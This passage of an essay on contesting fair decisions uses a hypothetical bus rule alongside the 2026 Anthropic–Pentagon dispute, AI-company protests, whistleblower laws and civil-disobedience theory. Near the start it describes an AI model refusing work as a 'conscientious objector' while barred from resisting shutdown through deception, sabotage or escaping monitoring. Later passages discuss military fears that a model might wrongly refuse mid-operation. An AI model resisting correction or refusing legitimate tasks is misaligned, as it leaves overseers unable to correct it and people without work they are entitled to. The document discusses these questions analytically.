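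Developers have also written rules for when an AI model may decline a task. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows a model to refuse sufficiently unethical work as a "conscientious objector". The model may also express disagreement through legitimate channels, but it must not resist correction or shutdown through deception, sabotage or attempts to escape monitoring. The dispatcher would be under similar limits if he could refuse to release a bus but not disable it. The comparison fails because one of the nine other dispatchers can take his place, whereas if the company used copies of one model to release every bus, they might all refuse on the same night. Anthropic's rule also doesn't depend on whether a model has a conscience, since a refusal can prevent harm to other people even if it has none.

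## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to let it use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not drop two restrictions, and within a week the department had designated the company a risk to national security. The government said accountable officials should decide how the military uses AI, while Anthropic said some uses were unsafe or wrong even if those officials approved them.

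### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

Most of the facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

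That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. On 9 January, during these talks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

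Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He said he would designate the company a supply chain risk if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

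On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The laws are meant to protect military systems from sabotage and infiltration, and the government had never publicly used them against an American company, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

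### The rule for suppliers and the penalty for refusing it

The department made two decisions, which commentary often treats as one. It required suppliers to permit any lawful use, and then it penalized Anthropic for refusing.

The department had the right to make the rule, since a buyer can set its own terms. Lin calls the department "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor. Hegseth also answers to an elected president. It is harder to say that he followed a fair procedure, as the bus council did. Anthropic could argue about its own contract for three months, but Lin's account of the facts doesn't mention him consulting suppliers or the public before he issued the general rule.

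That matters less than it would for a law, because the rule amounted to an offer. A supplier could turn it down and lose the sale without breaking any law. Anthropic's refusal was therefore not disobedience, so it was not quite conscientious refusal in Rawls's sense. It would have come closer if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, which would have turned the offer into an order.

The penalty needed a much stronger justification. Suppose the bus council insists that its software supplier allow driving in snow. The supplier can decline and lose the contract. If the council then bans every firm that sells to the city, including the caterers, from buying anything from that supplier, it is doing more than choosing software. Hegseth announced a ban this broad on 27 February, and the government later conceded in court that no statute authorised it. The formal designations were narrower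 and excluded Anthropic from defence work.

Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement procedures. The government replied that these would not adequately deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, since other defence firms also build Claude into what they sell. Subcontracting does differ from direct contracting, but Lin found no sign that the department had relied on that difference when it made the designation, and she thought ordinary procurement rules already covered risky subcontractors.

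Anthropic objected to the substance of the rule because it thought two of the permitted uses were unsafe or wrong, regardless of how the department had decided to permit them. It objected to the penalty partly on procedural grounds, saying it had no chance to respond beforehand. It also said the government was punishing it for criticism. A hearing would not have resolved that complaint, just as the bus council could not have justified silencing its critics by holding more hearings.

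### Who decides how the military uses AI?

Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of a software company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *Federal appeals court rejects Anthropic bid to block Pentagon blacklist* (2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the same argument in a brief supporting the government. It holds that officials accountable to the president and the public must make decisions about the conduct of war (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

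The government also feared that a supplier's restrictions could make an operation fail. For example, Claude might be helping a ship's crew track incoming missiles and decline a request that it mistakes for an order to fire without human approval. The crew could then die because of a restriction written for a different situation. Michael said that in December Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. The institute adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter its technology is an operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. A military with thirty AI suppliers might also have to work around a different set of restrictions for each one.

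The department denied that it wanted to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department probably still fought hard for permission because it didn't want a company deciding where the limits lay, for example how much human involvement is enough.

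This is a strong argument for rejecting a supplier whose terms get in the way. It does not show that the supplier was obliged to accept the department's terms, because a right to decide how to use a product does not require anyone to sell it. It also does not show that every lawful use is acceptable, since officials can have the right to make a decision and still get it wrong.

### Safety, rights and conscience

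Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about safety. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

Like the engineer's estimate for the buses, this claim can be checked against an independent standard, and tests could do much to settle it. Companies seldom have an incentive to understate what their products can do, so the warning deserves some weight, although Anthropic may benefit from a reputation for caution. If a later model identified targets more accurately than soldiers do, Anthropic would have to drop this objection or find another. Even then, people could disagree about how many mistakes are too many,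 as the nurse and the council did over bus injuries.

Surveillance raised a smaller safety worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but the main objection was about rights. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. A more capable model would not resolve this objection, because it would be better at spying on people.

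Anthropic also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an official may be allowed to read what one person posts in public. If software reads everything that 300 million people post and compiles a file on each of them, every step might be lawful even though no legislature ever considered the result. Parnell replied that mass surveillance is illegal, but this does not fully answer Anthropic's argument, because the two sides may disagree about what the law already covers.

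The government could reasonably answer that Congress should fill any gap, not a company through a contract that voters never see. But Anthropic was restricting only its own product, and the department could buy another. Official approval also would not justify a programme that violated rights no vote can set aside, though people disagree about which programmes violate such rights.

Anthropic also made a narrower appeal to conscience, saying that giving up the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values" and erode the purpose for which its founders had created it. Whether or not a company can have a conscience, this is a reason for Anthropic not to supply a service, and the department can still find another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so, much as the dispatcher would let a colleague release the buses.

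But Amodei was also trying to change people's minds. In January he published an essay calling for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed them in a newspaper interview. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. A company can consistently ask to be excused from a task and argue in public that nobody should do it. Still, Anthropic's refusal put more pressure on the department than one dispatcher could put on a bus company. Anthropic had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

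The two sides still disagree about how much Anthropic prohibited. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that the company also ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Lin's order describes only the two restrictions as still in dispute, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company had permitted weapons development. Michael's description seems too broad, unless he has evidence the courts did not see.

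### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Each defines a supply chain risk in its own way.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, introduce malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, introduce malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
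| Court and date | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

In the California case, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The test was whether the government would have taken the same action if the company had kept quiet. If the department would blacklist a supplier for refusing a clause, whether the supplier refused privately or in the newspapers, it is acting on the refusal. If it would blacklist the supplier only for refusing in the newspapers, it is punishing speech.

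The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had made no public statements. It pointed out that the company had campaigned on AI safety for years without penalty until it refused the contract terms. Lin did not accept this argument. The restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance. Nothing in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

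Lin also noted that Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling its maker a saboteur. She held that Section 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but held that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and the majority considered this manipulation of the product.

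MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" because of how Anthropic had trained Claude. The majority also cited a disagreement about whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Lin had found it undisputed that Amodei told the department, before it acted, that the company did not object to that use.

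The courts also stressed different facts about Anthropic's control over Claude. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government dropped its claim to the contrary, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the D.C. Circuit still found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the models and could supply updates. These points can both be true, because Anthropic could not stop Claude in the middle of a mission but could train the next version to refuse more requests. The department reduces this danger by testing each new version and deciding when to install it, but tests can miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances.

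Henderson thought the majority had read the law too broadly. In her view, Congress wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not been thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation. Her worry is understandable, because every supplier restricts how its product functions in some way, as a truck maker does by limiting top speed. The majority can reply that the law also requires a risk to national security, but the Secretary has a great deal of room to decide when such a risk exists.

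The majority said that it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. That makes sense for the two definitions, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary", but it is harder to accept for the findings about motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the department excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, while Lin held that the government would not have acted as it did without Anthropic's public criticism. The courts could both be right if the wider bans punished speech and the exclusion from defence work followed from the refusal, but Lin's finding also covered one of the formal designations, and Hegseth made both designations on the same day.

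### The missing notice

On 4 March, Anthropic received a letter announcing the designation, which Hegseth had already made. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued. Hegseth justified acting at once by declaring an "urgent national security interest".

The government can fairly say that the designation was no surprise, because Hegseth had threatened Amodei with it in person. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had satisfied constitutional due process by promptly telling Anthropic its reasons and letting it contest them afterwards. Lin reached the opposite conclusion about the parallel designation. Anthropic knew that the department disliked its contract terms, but it had no chance to answer the claim that it was a security risk.

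An earlier chance to reply could have made a difference, because Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, and the company could have explained that it had no means of doing so. The claim of urgency is also doubtful, because the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. The department may have urgently needed to stop relying on Anthropic even if replacing Claude would take months, but it could then have waited a week to hear from the company.

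This is a procedural ground, so Anthropic could win on it and receive the same designation again after proper notice. A second designation seems quite likely in that case, because the department left the first in force after reconsidering it and defended it in court even after giving up the claim about controlling installed models.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, published in Lawfare, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when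 Congress's own words showed what threats it had in mind.

A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs in support. Foretek (2026) reported for Law360 that they defended Anthropic's position as good for America's lead in AI and consistent with Catholic teaching. The theologians' support shows that people outside the company share its moral concerns, though the majority had already granted that its intentions were good. On 18 November the government opposed the request, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

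The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but neither Trump's government-wide ban nor Hegseth's wider boycott is in force.

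### What the refusal cost and what it achieved

Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stayed in force, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars, but Lin blocked the wider bans on 26 March. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries, and one partner had switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation, calling the harm a "relatively contained risk" to a single company.

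Anthropic evidently had the money to withstand the designation. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it raised $81.3 billion in November by selling shares to the public. A small firm that sold mainly to defence contractors might not have survived the same designation, and trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic's success is therefore weak evidence that other suppliers are free to refuse.

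Anthropic's refusal meant it did not have to provide Claude for uses it thought wrong, but it did less to protect the people the company was worried about, because Hegseth had other suppliers, including OpenAI. If another company's model is no more reliable than Claude, moving the work there does not make autonomous weapons less dangerous. It also does not help people under surveillance unless the new supplier insists on similar limits or the department chooses to observe them.

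Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic was right about weapons or surveillance. Lin's finding of retaliation would stand even if the company's fears were unfounded, because the government may not punish even mistaken criticism. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the law would apply equally to a company that was right about both uses.

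## What an objector may do

Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon's terms because they amounted to an offer, but the engineer and the passenger cannot opt out of the bus rule, since the buses will run through their streets whether or not they agree. They can try to change the rule by writing to a newspaper, chaining the depot gates or doing something in between. In general, the further a step departs from compliance, the stronger the case an objector needs before taking it. The fairness of the council's procedure is also a much stronger reason against some steps than others.

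### Public argument and appeals

The engineer needs almost no proof before arguing in public that the rule is wrong. She may publish her figures even if they turn out to be mistaken, because other people can check them. The fairness of the hearings counts only against making false claims about them. She accepts that the councillors read and answered her submission, so she cannot honestly tell a reporter that they ignored her.

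To get a decision changed on appeal, an objector needs a ground that the appeal rules recognise. If she only repeats what she said at the hearing, the council can fairly reply that it has already answered her. It can't fairly say that if she brings evidence the councillors never saw, such as a new skid test.

The buses can normally keep running while an appeal is pending. If every appeal suspended the rule, one resident could stop the service just by filing one. A panel should suspend the rule only if the appeal looks strong and a few weeks' delay would do little harm compared with the injuries it might prevent.

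### Is an appeal part of the procedure?

The council's procedure was fair partly because it included a route of appeal, which accountability for reasonableness also requires.

If the procedure invites people to appeal with new reasons, the engineer's objection to the rule seems to be one more step in the procedure. The council could then argue that no substantive objection survives a fair procedure, because the procedure isn't over until she has appealed and received an answer.

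But someone who appeals usually makes two claims. The engineer claims that the panel should consider her skid test and that the buses will injure too many people. If the panel considers the test properly, it gives her everything she could demand as a matter of procedure, but the buses will still injure six people a year if it then wrongly rejects the test.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people who live under AI systems need a "credible second look", meaning challenges they can use, impartial review, and remedies that fix the rules as well as individual outcomes. He wants this because people are more likely to regard power as rightful if they can contest it. That is a good reason to set up an appeal panel, but it doesn't establish how the panel should decide.

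One can therefore ask whether an objection would still stand if the appeal failed. Suppose a student appeals against the longer hours because the council undercounted students. If the panel recounts them and confirms the decision, he has no injustice left to complain about, because cheaper fares and longer hours were both acceptable. The engineer's objection, however, would still stand after a failed appeal.

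The appeal rules also determine which objections can be heard. A panel that may correct only factual errors will hear the engineer's objection but not that of the passenger, who says the rule denies her equal access. She could reasonably complain that such narrow appeal rules are unfair. Wider rules would let her make her objection, but whether it is sound would still depend on what the city owes her.

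### Reopening a decision

A resident who wants a new vote must show why the council should reopen a question it has already decided. If she raises the same question with the same evidence, the fairness of the first vote counts heavily against her. Other people have also made plans based on the result, including cleaners who took jobs that end at three in the morning.

Repeated votes can also be unfair in themselves. Suppose a motion to put staff back on the buses has a one in five chance of passing each time, depending on which councillors are absent. If its supporters can demand five votes and need to win only once, they have about a two in three chance of success.

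On the other hand, a council that never reconsidered would be stuck with its mistakes. Three grounds for reopening a decision seem reasonable:

- New evidence, if it could change the decision and the objector could not reasonably have produced it earlier. The skid test would qualify, but a fresh summary of the old test records would not.
- Clear error, such as a mistake in the officials' multiplication that anyone can check.
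- Changed circumstances, for example if the city doubles the distance the buses drive and so doubles the expected injuries.

These grounds suit the engineer much better than the passenger, who has no new data and has found no error in the arithmetic. The council could also accept new arguments, as de Fine Licht proposes, but a good lawyer can nearly always find one. It might do better to accept only important arguments that it did not address in its published reasons. If the council never explained why the passenger should have to book a van an hour ahead when everyone else can just turn up, she could ask it to.

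Reopening also favours people with time and money. If an application takes forty hours to prepare and a lawyer charges £200 an hour, it costs £8,000. The bus manufacturer could pay that every year to seek a higher injury limit, while the passenger might not be able to afford it once. Strict grounds for reopening don't remove this advantage, because gathering new evidence costs money too.

The council could reduce the problem by paying for tests itself, publishing the accident records, and making the rule expire after two years unless the council votes to renew it. The passenger would then get another hearing without having to win the right to one.

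### Going to court

To win in court, an objector has to show that the decision broke the law, not merely that it was wrong. If the procedure was fair, judges are unlikely to reweigh the injury estimates, since courts usually leave such judgements to the body that held the hearings. A fair procedure matters much less if the law forbids the outcome, as the Dutch court found with the SyRI legislation. The passenger could sue under a law against disability discrimination. The engineer could ask a court to enforce the council's own limit if the accident records showed that the service was exceeding it.

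### Protest and the San Francisco police robots

People don't have to prove their case before they protest lawfully. But after a fair vote, councillors have reason not to treat a crowd as a second vote. If 300 people march against the buses, the councillors learn that those people care a great deal, and perhaps hear an argument they had missed, but they don't learn what everyone else thinks.

Protesters helped change a decision in San Francisco. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors approved a policy that let police use robots to apply potentially lethal force in extreme circumstances. The vote was 8 to 3, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). Officers would have operated the robots remotely, so a person would still have decided whether to kill. The dispute was about killing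 from a distance, and nobody had to judge whether software could identify a target.

More than 100 people protested at City Hall the following Monday, according to the press release *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*. The next day the supervisors banned lethal force by robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

Reports of that vote differ. Fortune's *San Francisco bans killer robots week after authorizing deadly force* (2022), an Associated Press report, calls it unanimous, but San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD's killer robots are off the table for now* (2022) reports 8 to 3. On either count, at least five supervisors who had approved lethal force a week earlier voted to ban it.

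The press release mentions questions about whether the first vote had met the state's transparency requirements, which would be a procedural ground for voting again. But Supervisor Gordon Mar, who changed sides, gave substantive reasons in a statement quoted by California Globe (2022). He worried about the precedent for other cities and denied that making state violence "more remote, distanced, & less human" was a step forward.

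Mar's reasons do not fit any of the three grounds for reopening, so the protesters could not have used them to demand a new vote. The reversal was still proper, because the grounds limit only what objectors can demand, and a board that has the right to decide may also change its mind. Supporters of the police policy can campaign for another vote too, although, as San Francisco Bay View pointed out, any later compromise has to start from a ban.

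Protesters against AI companies are usually not contesting a decision that was put to a vote. On 11 July 2026 about 400 people marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). The organisers wanted the head of every major AI company to promise to pause development of the most advanced models if all the others credibly did the same.

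Hunger strikes are usually lawful too, but they put more pressure on the decision-maker. In September 2025 activists fasted outside the offices of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, where one fast lasted 30 days. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that neither company responded. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike at Anthropic. He wants the company to lobby for a treaty and to stop using AI to improve its own models. In Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, he says it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days.

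Callender's willingness to suffer is good evidence that he is sincere, but not that his fears are correct. A council that gave way to one hunger striker would also have trouble if someone on the other side started fasting.

### Disclosing wrongdoing

Whistleblowers often have to break a promise of confidentiality, so they need good grounds for believing that their information reveals wrongdoing or serious danger. A fair procedure is a reason not to leak papers simply out of dislike for the result, but it is a very weak reason not to disclose information that the decision-makers never had.

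Suppose a technician at the bus manufacturer knows that the company left three serious injuries out of the test records. In that case, the test buses injured five people in 2 million km, not the two recorded. At that rate the service would injure five people a year, which is over the council's limit even before any allowance for rain. By telling the council, the technician would help it apply its own rule.

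The law protects only some disclosures. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the most advanced AI models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the bill protects any employee of these companies who reports a violation of it. The bill also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation.

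The threshold is high. Under the definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), the developer's model must risk contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the model poses such a risk. According to the text on FindLaw, she may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but the list does not include journalists.

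The bill also requires large developers to accept anonymous internal reports. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, developers must send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem and normally share the reports with their directors at least quarterly.

The European Union has protected people who report AI Act violations from retaliation since 2 August 2026, the date given in eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, though some member states may be slow to apply it. California's legislators removed contractors from their bill, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records.

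European reports can also lead to action. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that on the same date the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models.

The two laws differ most over dangers that don't involve a violation. California protects a risk assessor who believes that a lawful release could kill thousands of people, but under the AI Act she would need to point to a violation. The California bill would not protect the bus technician, because the manufacturer doesn't train the kind of models it covers and the injuries are far below its threshold. In Europe, product safety rules might protect her.

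### Singer's fair compromise

Civil disobedience goes further, because the objector openly breaks the law to change a law or policy. In *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in a democracy have a special reason not to do this.

Singer imagines people who share a common room and disagree about how to run it. If each of them tried to impose his view, the strongest would win. An equal vote is a fair compromise, because everyone gives up the same thing, the chance to get his way by force. Someone who disobeys because he lost is taking back a power that everybody else has given up. Singer thinks voting adds another reason to comply, since it leads others to expect that you will accept the result.

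These reasons can be outweighed. Singer also distinguishes disobeying to force the majority to give way from disobeying to ask it to reconsider. The second is easier to square with a fair compromise. The passenger could ask for reconsideration by sitting in front of one bus for ten minutes while a reporter watches. If she disabled the whole fleet until the council gave in, she would be claiming more than an equal say in the decision.

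The argument is weaker for a city than for a common room, because residents elected their councillors on many issues at once and never voted on the buses.

### When may people break the law?

Rawls's account of civil disobedience, in *A Theory of Justice*, also assumes a society that is already nearly just. He thinks disobedience should be public, non-violent and conscientious, and that people who engage in it should accept the legal consequences. He sets three conditions for it:

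- The injustice is substantial and clear. He has in mind serious violations of equal liberty and blatant violations of fair equality of opportunity.
- The objectors have already appealed to the majority in good faith, and lawful means have failed. In extreme cases they need not try these means first.
- The objectors show restraint if so many groups have an equally good case that disorder would follow if they all disobeyed at once.

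The engineer would struggle to meet the requirement of clarity, since careful people disagree about her estimate. Rawls also says little about dangers in his conditions. A risk of death can be as serious as a lost liberty, but it is often harder to establish.

In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas argues that people sometimes have an obligation to resist injustice, which can justify covert or otherwise uncivil disobedience. She relies on principles that philosophers have used to defend a duty to obey the law. Fairness, for example, is supposed to require people who benefit from a common scheme to do their part in it. But if the scheme exploits or excludes others, Delmas thinks fairness can require those who benefit to resist it. On this view, the passenger's neighbours, who benefit from the cheaper night service, may have a duty to oppose her exclusion.

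People with a duty to resist an injustice could often fulfil that duty by lawful means, such as campaigning for attendants on the buses. But people who are wrong about an injustice can feel just as obliged to resist. If the dispatcher's friends secretly disabled the buses, other residents would have no chance to answer them, so covert action needs a much stronger justification than open protest.

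### A minority that always loses

The passenger's position changes if wheelchair users are a persistent minority that has lost every vote on transport for twenty years, because they have kept losing something important. Losing every vote proves little by itself, since someone who wanted all the buses painted purple would also lose every time without being wronged.

Under Singer's argument, the passenger gave up the chance to impose her views in exchange for an equal say. If she has had no influence on transport in twenty years, the compromise has given her little, and her special reason to obey the transport rules is weak. She also has a stronger case under Rawls's conditions than she would after one vote, because she can point to a long record of failed appeals and a cumulative loss of opportunity. Under Delmas's argument, the responsibility would extend to her neighbours.

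I think this would justify a short, open blockade of a bus if she had tried the appeals and made sure nobody was stranded. It would not justify damaging the brakes, which would endanger people who have not wronged her. The engineer cannot use this argument, because she has lost only one vote about a disputed number.

### Blockades at AI companies

On 22 February 2025, members of the group Stop AI chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026), police told them they could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away, but they refused to move. One of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, argued at her trial that the danger of advanced AI made the blockade necessary. The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for her.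 In June 2026, the jury rejected her argument and convicted her on four counts, including trespass.

Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that, according to her lawyer, the judge then dismissed on free speech grounds the count of interfering with a business. She was sentenced to 14 days in jail, or seven after credit, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* reports that when she began serving her sentence on 14 August, she was believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

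The blockade was open and non-violent, and she accepted the punishment, so it had the form of civil disobedience that Rawls describes. It is less clear that it met his conditions, because experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and the protesters could have stayed on the sidewalk. Singer's argument gives her no reason to accept OpenAI's decisions, in which she had no say, but it gives her some reason to obey the trespass law, which an elected legislature made. The verdict does not settle whether she was right about AI.

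Other people have continued the blockades. On 10 August 2026, police removed about 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested and cited four people for blocking the company's entrance (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*).

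Kaufmyn said after her sentencing that Stop AI was turning its attention to San Francisco's supervisors. In September, protesters from another group ended a march at City Hall by asking the city to declare a local AI emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). The supervisors could declare one, but they have little power to regulate the companies. California's Senate Bill 53 overrides local rules on how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risk. Callender has instead asked Californians to call the governor and request a legislative session, which is more likely to reach people with the authority to act.

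## Do fair procedures make people accept decisions they think wrong?

Most residents who dislike the bus rule will never block a gate or file an appeal. They will complain to their neighbours, then either get used to the buses or go on resenting them. The council probably held its hearings partly in the hope that people would get used to the buses. Psychologists have been testing since the 1970s whether hearings have that effect.

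These psychologists measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide. Whether it actually has that right is a separate question. If the councillors had secretly settled the matter before the hearings but sat through them patiently and took notes, residents might believe that the council had earned its right to decide. If the hearings were honest but a false rumour spread that the manufacturer had bribed the councillors, most of the city might deny the council's right to make a rule that was well within its powers.

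### Losing after a hearing

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker staged mock legal disputes in the 1970s and varied how much control the parties had over presenting their case. People thought a procedure was fairer when it gave them more control, and they were more satisfied with the result even if they lost. Psychologists call this the fair process effect.

The chance to change the result can't be the only reason people want a say, as Thibaut and Walker assumed it was. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind and two colleagues set students a work target and let some of them comment only after the target was fixed. These students thought the procedure less fair than students who had commented beforehand did, but fairer than students who never got to comment did. Lind and Tom Tyler had already suggested in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) that people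 take the way an authority treats them as a sign of whether it respects them as members of the group, and so care about politeness and neutrality as well as influence.

If Lind and Tyler are right, a hearing can placate people without affecting the decision. Zalnieriute accuses companies and governments of exploiting something close to this effect.

Much of the later research was about individuals dealing with an authority, such as a driver stopped by the police. The driver can see how the officer treats him, and the decision is about him alone. The bus vote is different because it sets a rule for the whole city, and most residents will only have read about the hearings.

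### Twenty-eight experiments in Sweden

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2016), Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues tested rules of this kind. In most of their experiments, they asked people to imagine that their municipality was deciding something, usually whether to ban religious symbols in schools. Participants said which decision they wanted, then learned what the decision was and who had made it, for example local voters, councillors or expert officials.

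In nine experiments, researchers gave school classes about $290 each to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and randomly assigned how each class would decide. They then asked the pupils how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept the decision and comply with it.

In all 27 of Esaiasson and colleagues' main experiments, getting the decision they wanted made people significantly more willing to accept it. The procedure had a significant overall effect in only seven. They describe the effect of the outcome as about twice as strong as that of the procedure, but this understates their results, since it was more than twice as strong in 26 of the 27 experiments.

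The remaining experiment used a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults and a live political issue, whether municipalities should ban begging. Getting the decision they preferred raised participants' acceptance by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to councillors raised it by 0.02, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

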